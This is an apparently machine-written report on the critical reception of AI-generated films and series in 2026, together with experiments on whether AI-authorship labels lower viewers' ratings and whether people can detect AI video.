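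Each instalment was meant to appear on the 250th anniversary of the event it covers. The first two, about 1 and 10 January 1776, were late, appearing on Time magazine's YouTube channel on 29 and 30 January 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Darren Aronofsky wages war on art*. The early instalments all last less than five minutes.

People did much of the work on the series. The press release quoted in PetaPixel's *Darren Aronofsky Debuts AI-Generated Series on the American Revolution* (2026) says that artists made the images with several AI tools, members of the American screen actors' union recorded the voices, and a post-production team edited the footage, mixed the sound and adjusted the colours. The series also has an original score, and The Mary Sue reports that its human writers were led by Lucas Sussman.

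Darren Aronofsky's AI-made series about the American Revolution used human writers and voices but drew complaints similar to those about the Odyssey episode. The A.V. Club's *Darren Aronofsky, Google DeepMind, and Salesforce proudly present an AI-merican Revolution*, which was based on the trailer, criticized its "repetitive camera movements" and "waxen characters".

The New Republic's *The Revolutionary Crappiness of Darren Aronofsky's On This Day … 1776* describes faces more closely than any review of the *Odyssey* episode does. In one close-up, King George III has rubbery skin, a sharp ear beside a blurred and scaly cheek, and fine lines on his forehead like the engraving on a banknote. He moves in twitches, and the characters' voices don't match their mouths.

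The New Republic's reviewer found the mismatch between the lips and the speech bizarre even though professional actors had spoken the lines, so actors might not have rescued the *Odyssey* episode.

Other complaints would fit either production. The New Republic's reviewer found the editing feverish, with too few wide shots to show where anything was happening, and the story so rushed that nearly every line had to explain something. The reviewer also thought longer conversations felt like the scripted scenes between levels of a video game. The *Odyssey* episode reminded Hawking and TechCrunch's reviewer of video games too.

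A reviewer excerpted in Briefly's *Uncanny Valley Forge!* thought the AI tools struggled to produce more than about ten seconds at a time, or anything eventful, which left a montage of static scenes with gentle pans and zooms. When the king snatches a paper from an aide, several jump cuts replace one continuous movement.

The same review joked that the series constantly labels its characters because the "fake white guys are basically identical". The labels are clumsy, but similar ones would have helped viewers tell the characters apart in the *Odyssey* episode.

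More careful selection by a professional team didn't catch every error either. The Nightly's *Primordial Soup* reports a pamphlet on which the word "America" is garbled. Like the earplug, this error is visible to anyone in a paused frame.

Critics were about as harsh on Darren Aronofsky's AI-made American Revolution series as on the Odyssey episode, though Musk had nothing to do with the series. Angie Han of The Hollywood Reporter, quoted in Futurism's *Slop Begets Slop*, accepted that it was a well-funded and apparently sincere attempt to use AI as an artist's tool, but still called it slop. Kotaku saw it as a test of whether a famous director could make the technology serve his own ends, and thought it failed spectacularly. Johnston, in *Darren Aronofsky's AI American Revolution Is Even Worse Than It Looks*, contrasted it with historical re-enactments, in which real people put themselves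 in the place of the dead.

These critics weren't neutral. PC Gamer's writer admitted that the magazine is generally critical of AI, and Aronofsky's reputation for physical, gritty films made the waxy faces seem like a betrayal. Bubbleblabber's *On This Day… 1776 Launches From Darren Aronofsky* reports that some technology enthusiasts praised the historical scale the makers achieved on a small budget. But one YouTube commenter wrote "What a terrible time to have eyes," as quoted in eWEEK's *Darren Aronofsky Reimagines the Revolutionary War Through AI* (2026).

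Google's and xAI's video models drew the same complaints about waxy faces, poor lip movement and a reliance on short shots, which suggests that these flaws come largely from the technology. The overlap is weaker evidence that the technology caused the storytelling problems, because both teams chose to squeeze famous events into a few minutes and fill the screen with men in period costume making speeches. The New Republic's reviewer minded the "failure of imagination" more than the ugly pictures, and suspected that the effort of working with AI had crowded out other creative decisions.

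Google's *Behind "ANCESTRA"* describes Primordial Soup's earlier short, *Ancestra*, as a mixture of live action, generated footage and ordinary visual effects. Defector (2026) still found its whispered narration from a mother to her unborn child ponderous, and thought the short could pass for a drug commercial.

### The million-dollar advertisement

xAI had already tried to show off Grok Imagine with a contest in February, around the Super Bowl. Entrants had 48 hours to make an advertisement with version 1.0, and the winner received $1 million, ten times the top prize in August's *Odyssey* contest.

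No Film School's *This AI Slop Ad Just Won $1 Million* left readers to judge the winner but criticised the results as a group for awkward, unnatural characters, inconsistent lighting and oddly synchronised sound. It predicted that the tools would keep improving but would not replace real filmmaking soon.

An advertisement should be easier to make than an episode. A 30-second ad needs only three ten-second clips. At the 95% matching rate used earlier as an illustration, all three would match about 86% of the time, compared with 12% for the episode's 42 clips. Uneven lighting in such a short ad suggests either a lower matching rate or work rushed to fit into 48 hours.

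No Film School didn't criticize pace or story, but an advertisement can work with just one joke or striking image and is too short to drag. The February complaints about characters and sound returned in October, despite two rounds of updates and a professional studio being in charge.

### AI work that people liked

Neural Viz, a comedy series by the filmmaker Josh Kerrigan, is probably the best-known counterexample. Kerrigan writes the scripts and voices the characters himself, and uses AI for the pictures. Wired profiled him under the headline *The Future of AI Isn't Just Slop*. In a passage that the blogger Tim Boucher quotes, the profile describes an invented world with its own language, characters and history.

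Many YouTube commenters told Kerrigan that his videos belonged on Adult Swim, an American late-night block of cartoons for adults. When he met producers connected with it, one suggested that he might not need them, because power had shifted to creators. The remark may have been a compliment or a polite refusal. Unlike the users quoted about the *Odyssey* episode, the commenters wanted more of Kerrigan's series.

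Kerrigan's format suits the tools. His characters are aliens who talk to the camera in mock documentaries, so viewers don't know how their faces should move, and an odd expression may be funny. Interviews also need few reactions from listeners and no large-scale scenes such as a fleet of ships. The performances start with one person's voice and comic timing. The technology still has faults, but they do less damage in his work than in a tragedy about a king leaving his family.

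*Dreams of Violets*, a film of about 74 minutes by Ash and Pooya Koosha, reconstructs a massacre of Iranian protesters in January 2026 through the deaths of five people in a Tehran alley, witnessed by a ten-year-old child. The Tribeca Festival in New York selected it for 2026, making it the first fully AI-generated feature at a major festival. Production took two months and cost less than $2,000, according to *"Dreams of Violets" to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*, a press release from Fountain 0, the company behind the film.

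Reviewers disagreed about the Tribeca film far more than they did about the *Odyssey* episode. TheWrap found the reason for making the film more interesting than the method, and described it as an attempt to capture the fear, grief and resilience of ordinary people. The A.V. Club's *We watched Tribeca's AI snuff film so you don't have to* called it an insult to filmmakers and to the Iranians whose deaths it dramatises.

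Festival selection is a form of recognition, but the film's novelty may have helped it get in. According to a comment published by Prof G Media, a film with out-of-focus shots, badly synchronised sound and other technical errors would never normally get into a prestigious festival, and an all-AI film is only a curiosity. The subject probably helped too. A conventional crew could hardly have restaged these killings in Tehran, so the Kooshas had a reason to use AI that the *Odyssey*'s makers lacked, because Nolan's version was already in cinemas.

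The film is also relevant to Musk's deadline. If the press release is right, two people new to directing finished a feature-length AI film in less time than it took for Musk's promise to produce a seven-minute episode. The $2,000 figure presumably excludes their labour, and the film had many technical faults, but length alone can't explain why only one episode exists.

The newest case is *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science-fiction anthology that opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December. AI generated every image, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026). Its director, Zack London, built his following with AI-generated shorts under the name Gossip Goblin. In *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, Cheng (2026) wrote that the film could test how willing audiences are to watch AI films.

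London insists that he didn't just click a button. Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) reports that about 31 people worked on the film, that the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year, and that the voices and music are human. The crew included a co-writer, editors, animators and foley artists, who make everyday sounds such as footsteps. The American film academy still ruled in November that the film was ineligible for the animated feature Oscar, because its rules define animation as a human craft.

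Two days after the film opened, WCBM's *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (2026) found no reviews by critics and a few mixed ones from the audience. One person called the film "bold, unsettling, and deeply resonant" and praised the voice actors. Another found it boring, ugly and illogical. A third, who said they loved AI content, thought it looked mostly beautiful, but the weak story made them sleepy. WCBM couldn't confirm that any of these reviewers had seen the film.

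The third comment closely resembles TechCrunch's verdict on the *Odyssey* episode, even though the commenter supported the film. A single anonymous comment is weak evidence, though, and the wide release on 22 January 2027 should provide better evidence.

### Which complaints recur

This table sets the productions side by side. The accounts of them don't always name the video models.

| Production | Date and length | Image tools | Known human work | Praise | Blame |
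|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Odyssey* episode | October 2026, 7 minutes | Grok Imagine | Direction and editing | Landscapes, some sea shots | Acting, pace, story, joins |
| July clip | July 2026, about 3 minutes | Grok Imagine | Not disclosed | None from the critics cited here | Earplug, oars, stilted dialogue |
| *On This Day… 1776* | From January 2026, under 5 minutes each | Several, with Google DeepMind's technology | Writing, voices, score, editing | Scale on a small budget | Waxy faces, lips, cutting, exposition |
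| Game-day advertisements | February 2026, advertisement length | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Entrants' work over 48 hours | The $1 million prize | Characters, lighting, sound |
| Neural Viz | Continuing web series | Not named | Scripts and voices by one person | Invented world, viewers wanting it on television | None in the passages Boucher quotes |
| *Dreams of Violets* | June 2026, about 74 minutes | Not named | Direction and production by two brothers | Purpose and subject | Technical errors, taste |
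| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | December 2026, feature | Not named | About 31 people, including writers, actors and musicians | Images, voices | Boredom, weak story |

Trouble with speech or lip movement appears in the first four rows, across different tools and promoters, so it is the problem most likely to be a fault of the technology. Boredom and weak stories also recur, but their cause is harder to identify because cheap tools attract many people who have never had to keep an audience's attention. London made this point when he compared AI video to SoundCloud, where anyone can publish music and much of it is bad.

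The sample is small and uneven. One production cost $2,000, while another took a large team a year, and a comedy about aliens needs different things from a war story. Journalists also write more about failures by famous people. For example, *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film To Screen* (Stereogum, 2026) recalls that critics savaged Steven Soderbergh's John Lennon documentary, which experimented with AI, at Cannes this year. A dull AI short by an unknown filmmaker usually gets no reviews.

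Brian Welk, a reporter for the film site IndieWire, watched six hours of lesser-known AI shorts as a juror at the Reply AI Film Festival in Venice. *What I Learned Watching Six Hours of Gen-AI Short Films* (2026), from gen-ai.news, summarises his account. He repeatedly saw the same visual styles in unrelated films. Many makers chose dreamlike or surreal images, which suit the tools and hide their weaknesses, and the storytelling often fell short of the technical novelty.

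Welk found some entries stronger than others, so the tools don't produce the same faults in every film. His account also makes the *Odyssey* episode look like an unusually risky choice. Its makers asked viewers to believe in ordinary human faces, in a story many already knew, without a dreamlike setting that might have excused flaws.

### The comparison with early cinema

The first films had little story either. In *Spectacle, weirdness, and novelty*, Leotta, who teaches at Victoria University of Wellington, compares AI video to the "cinema of attractions", film scholar Tom Gunning's term for the period from about 1895 to 1908. The Lumière brothers' film of a train pulling into a station and Georges Méliès's trick films were made to astonish people, and storytelling took over only in the 1910s. Leotta sees the same appeal in AI clips, and the same mixture of awe and disappointment when the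 flaws show. Many educated people also dismissed early film as a lowbrow fad.

The comparison explains some of the reception well. Reviewers praised single shots of sea and coast, which work as attractions, but lost patience when the episode needed a story. The Lumières' train film lasts about 50 seconds. The episode is roughly eight times as long, and although novelty can fill the first minute, the other six also need characters and a plot.

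The comparison with early film is less persuasive as an excuse. Early filmmakers had to work out for themselves how to join shots into a story, and The New Republic notes that in 1915 the usual methods were at most about a decade old. Walker and Wonder Studios could draw on more than a century of films. Musk had also promised a rival to Nolan, so they were offering more than a curiosity.

Novelty may also attract fewer people this time. In remarks to The Telegraph quoted by RedShark News, Nolan said that young people had rejected AI-generated work faster than he had ever seen anyone reject a supposedly revolutionary technology. He is not impartial, but Cheng also reports strong resistance among younger audiences to the idea of AI films.

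The history of cinema doesn't show that AI video will mature as film did. People remember the Lumières because film succeeded, and they forget most of the inventions that failed. Enthusiasts in the film business also made bad predictions. The New Republic quotes the director D. W. Griffith, who predicted in 1915 that within ten years schoolchildren would be taught practically everything by moving pictures and would never have to read history again.

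Films shot on phones are a more recent precedent. Bordoloi (2026), in *What The First Fully AI Film To Enter A Major Festival Says*, recalls that they had begun to appear by 2009, but that the argument about them ended only in 2015 with Sean Baker's *Tangerine*, which was the best such film, though not the first. On this view, it will take one very good film to end the argument about AI video. But Baker filmed real actors, while the *Odyssey* episode had to generate its performances, which caused most of its trouble.

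## Experiments on how knowing that AI made a work changes judgement

Knowing that AI made a work can by itself lower people's rating of it, and all the episode's reviewers and commenters knew. To measure this effect, psychologists show everyone the same work, randomly tell some people that a human made it and others that AI did, and compare the ratings. Since the work is identical, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from what people were told. Adding a third group that is told nothing shows whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them.

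The early experiments used paintings. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews them and reports that people liked a picture less, and found it less beautiful, profound and valuable, when it was labelled as AI-made. Experiments with video are more relevant to the episode because it has dialogue and a plot, which paintings lack.

### Labels on video

In *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 618 South Korean adults a short video of a pair of hands, either writing with a fountain pen or dancing to a fast beat. People had made both videos without AI. One group saw the label "AI Generated", another saw "Creator Made", and a third saw no label. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much time, energy, practice and thought the video must have taken.

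The average rating was 4.19 without a label, 4.40 with the human label and 3.48 with the AI label. The drop from the AI label was about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's ratings vary), which chance could not explain. Chance could explain the small gain from the human label. The drop was about the same for the reflective and entertaining videos, and it was no larger among people who thought AI content was already flooding their feeds.

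Lim and colleagues measured perceived effort, not enjoyment, and part of the drop reflects a sensible inference, since nobody would have needed to practise penmanship if software had made the handwriting video. But perceiving more effort also made people more willing to follow a video's creator or look for similar videos.

*Made with AI* (2025), which combines TikTok data with six experiments, similarly found that telling viewers AI was used reduced engagement because they felt less connected to a creator who seemed to have made less effort. Lower perceived quality didn't explain the result. Disclosures that signalled more effort could reduce the loss, so the episode's makers might have benefited from publishing the production breakdown they had offered. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that viewers react differently to content that AI has only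 enhanced, because the human contribution is still clear.

Results vary between experiments. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes an experiment on short videos in which disclosure could raise engagement while lowering perceived quality. Curiosity might explain this, since people can click on a video or comment on it without thinking it is good.

The strongest contrary result comes from advertising. Marketing Dive reports that the research company MediaScience showed AI-made video ads to 900 Americans, with four kinds of AI label or none. Of those who saw no label, 63% liked the ad, compared with 69% or 70% of those who saw a text label and 56% of those who saw an icon. TV Technology's *Study* adds that none of the labels significantly affected liking or perceived production quality.

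Many viewers missed the labels, which weakens this evidence. Without a label, 36% realised that AI had made the ad, compared with 49% when text stayed on screen throughout. If the extra 13% of viewers had each become 20 points less likely to enjoy the ad, the share of the group who enjoyed it would have fallen by only 2.6 points. With about 180 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of ten points. MediaScience also has its own AI video platform, which gives it an interest in reassuring advertisers.

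### Labels on stories and film pitches

The largest samples come from research on writing. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), a PsyPost article, describes sixteen experiments in which 27,491 participants judged creative writing more harshly when they believed AI had produced it.

In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) showed 556 readers passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions of them by the language model GPT-4, with correct labels, false labels or none. The readers favoured passages labelled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points, which is a small effect by the usual convention. Haverals also tested 13 AI models as judges and found a bias of 34.3 points, so a chatbot wouldn't be a neutral reviewer of the episode either.

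Two smaller studies found no clear penalty for an AI label. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read a story of about 200 words, and the authorship label made no reliable difference to how much they enjoyed it or how creative they thought it was. Readers who felt more positive about AI were more willing to recommend a story labelled AI, but not one labelled human. With about 85 readers per label, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a third of a standard deviation.

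In *The reel deal?*, Crosby and McKenzie (2025) tested 500 people on film pitches and found no discernible bias against AI-generated synopses, even when AI had also chosen the director and cast. The pitched films would still have human actors, though, unlike the episode. The Reality Bending Lab has designed a closer test, using silent clips made by human filmmakers and labelled as either AI-made or human-made. Its participants include media professionals, so the study could show whether experience makes critics less influenced by the label.

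### Whether viewers can tell without a label

People who aren't told whether a video is AI-generated can tell only somewhat better than chance. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults everyday scenes, half real and half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. The participants classified 62.5% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

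*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used clips of one person speaking in public or giving an interview. Viewers correctly identified 52.6% of the AI videos and 76.0% of the real ones. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a similar figure for clips from commercial models (52.9%) and a higher one for clips from open-source models (68.6%).

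AI-generated film scenes may be a little easier to recognise than other AI-generated clips. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people to judge clips that included film material, history and landscapes. They recognised 43% of the clips generated from text as AI-generated, but 55% of those that imitated film scenes. The second figure comes from only two clips. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips animated from a still image, which could matter for the episode if its makers started from stills. But Sarfraz and colleagues used a different model for each method, so the difference between the methods may be due to the models.

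Both Xue and Sarfraz removed the sound, and speech was the most widespread complaint about the episode. Their clips were also short, and a longer video gives viewers more evidence. Xue and colleagues report an average sensitivity, d′, of 0.66, meaning that AI and real clips looked about two thirds of a standard deviation apart to a typical viewer. If each clip gave independent evidence, someone who combined n clips from the same source would classify the source correctly with a probability of

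Φ(d′√n / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One clip gives 63%, very close to the measured rate. Nine clips give 84%, and 42, the minimum for the episode at ten seconds each, give 98%. The true figure would be lower, because clips in one film tend to share the same strengths. Even so, most people would probably guess the episode's origin before the end without being told.

In October 2025, 41% of Americans thought they could tell if a live-action film included an AI-generated character, 15% thought they couldn't and 43% weren't sure, according to YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025). The 41% probably overestimate how well they could tell from a single silent shot.

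### Whether people like unlabelled AI work less

Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. Most also named a favourite. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture, slightly less than AI's 52% share of the set. Of these people, 80% believed a human had made their favourite.

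With the person and the picture held constant, participants were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge that a human had made a picture if it was their favourite. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may conclude that a person made it because they enjoy it. The data can't fully separate these explanations.

The result suggests that the episode's best landscapes could do well with viewers who didn't know AI had made them. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the episode, which includes ships with motionless oars, because the organiser of the picture test had removed AI images with obvious defects such as malformed hands.

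### What audiences say they would watch

Americans are more wary of AI-assisted entertainment than willing to try it, according to Luminate's survey *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content* (2026), and this reluctance could make viewers hostile to an AI film before it begins. People aged 55 and over are the most negative. Those aged 13 to 17 are more interested than not, but a 58-point gap separates them from people aged 18 to 24 on AI-scripted films and television. In Luminate's *AI & Media* (2026), film and television viewers are most uncomfortable when AI generates everything or replaces human performance. The episode uses generated actors in place of human performers.

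The research firm NRG found similar resistance among Generation Z, people born from about 1997 to 2012. Almost two thirds considered AI-generated main characters unacceptable, though 39% expressed some interest, according to *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»* on the Russian film site Фильм Про.

*Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes a 22-year-old who thought an animated scene in the horror film *Ice Cream Man* looked slightly wrong before he realised that AI had made it. He seems to have disliked the scene before he knew, but he is only one viewer, and he was recalling the film after its use of AI had caused a scandal.

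People's stated opinions also don't always match what they enjoy, as the picture test showed. Someone who tells a pollster that AI films are unacceptable might still watch a good one.

### Which complaints the label could explain

The complaints about the episode differ in how much they depend on knowing where it came from.

| Complaint | Could the AI label cause it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody made it | Yes, entirely | The objection is to the method |
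| "Soulless", no human warmth | To a large extent | People look for signs of a maker's effort and feeling |
| Boring or slow | Partly | Viewers may have less patience with work that seems effortless |
| Stiff speech, uncanny faces | Partly | Knowing about AI can make ordinary bad acting seem mechanical |
| Thin story | Slightly | A viewer can test this by trying to retell it |
| Frozen listeners, changing accents, mismatched shots at hard cuts | No | The faults are in the video, whatever the viewer believes |

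*How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 40 people watching real and AI-generated videos. Where people looked depended more on whether they believed a video was real than on whether it was. The paper suggests that merely knowing AI might be involved can make viewers search for anomalies. Alexander, who counted the ships and checked which way the sail was blowing, may have watched the episode this way. His observations can still be correct, but a viewer who thought humans had made the episode might have missed many of the same details or cared less about them.

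The AI label probably helped the episode in one respect, since some of the praise for the pictures depended on knowing that AI had made them. Hawking praised the correct number of fingers, which nobody would praise in a human cast, and TechCrunch's reviewer had expected something worse.

A rough calculation suggests that the AI label would leave most of the reviewers' dislike of the episode unexplained if it lowered their liking by half a standard deviation, as much as the drop in perceived effort that Lim and colleagues measured. All seven reviewers disliked the episode. For seven independent reviewers to have an even chance of all disliking it, each would need about a 91% chance of doing so. Without the label, that chance would fall to about 79%. The reviewers weren't fully independent or a random sample, so these figures are only an illustration.

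### Dislike of Musk

Musk's reputation is a separate influence that could have raised or lowered ratings, since his admirers had a reason to be generous and his critics had a reason to be harsh. If dislike of him lowered the reviewers' ratings by another half a standard deviation, the chance in the calculation above would fall from 79% to 62%, so most of them would still have disliked the episode.

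The evidence on reputation is less direct than the evidence on AI labels. Chen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which some people read poems under a known poet's name and others read the same poems labelled as the work of an AI program. The first group gave higher ratings, but they knew both that a human had written the poems and that the writer was famous, so the experiment can't show how much each mattered. Reviewers of the episode likewise learned about the AI and about Musk from the same publicity.

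Aronofsky's AI series got equally harsh reviews, which suggests that Musk's involvement wasn't necessary to provoke hostility, though Aronofsky's own reputation may have counted against the series.

There is no known blind test of the episode. A useful one would show individual shots or a single scene to people who hadn't seen the episode, because the full seven minutes would probably reveal that AI made it. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* varied the AI label and the picture quality of one Sora-made video separately, which produced four versions. A test of the episode could vary the AI label and Musk's name in the same way. With about 500 participants, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of a quarter of a standard deviation from either the label or the name.
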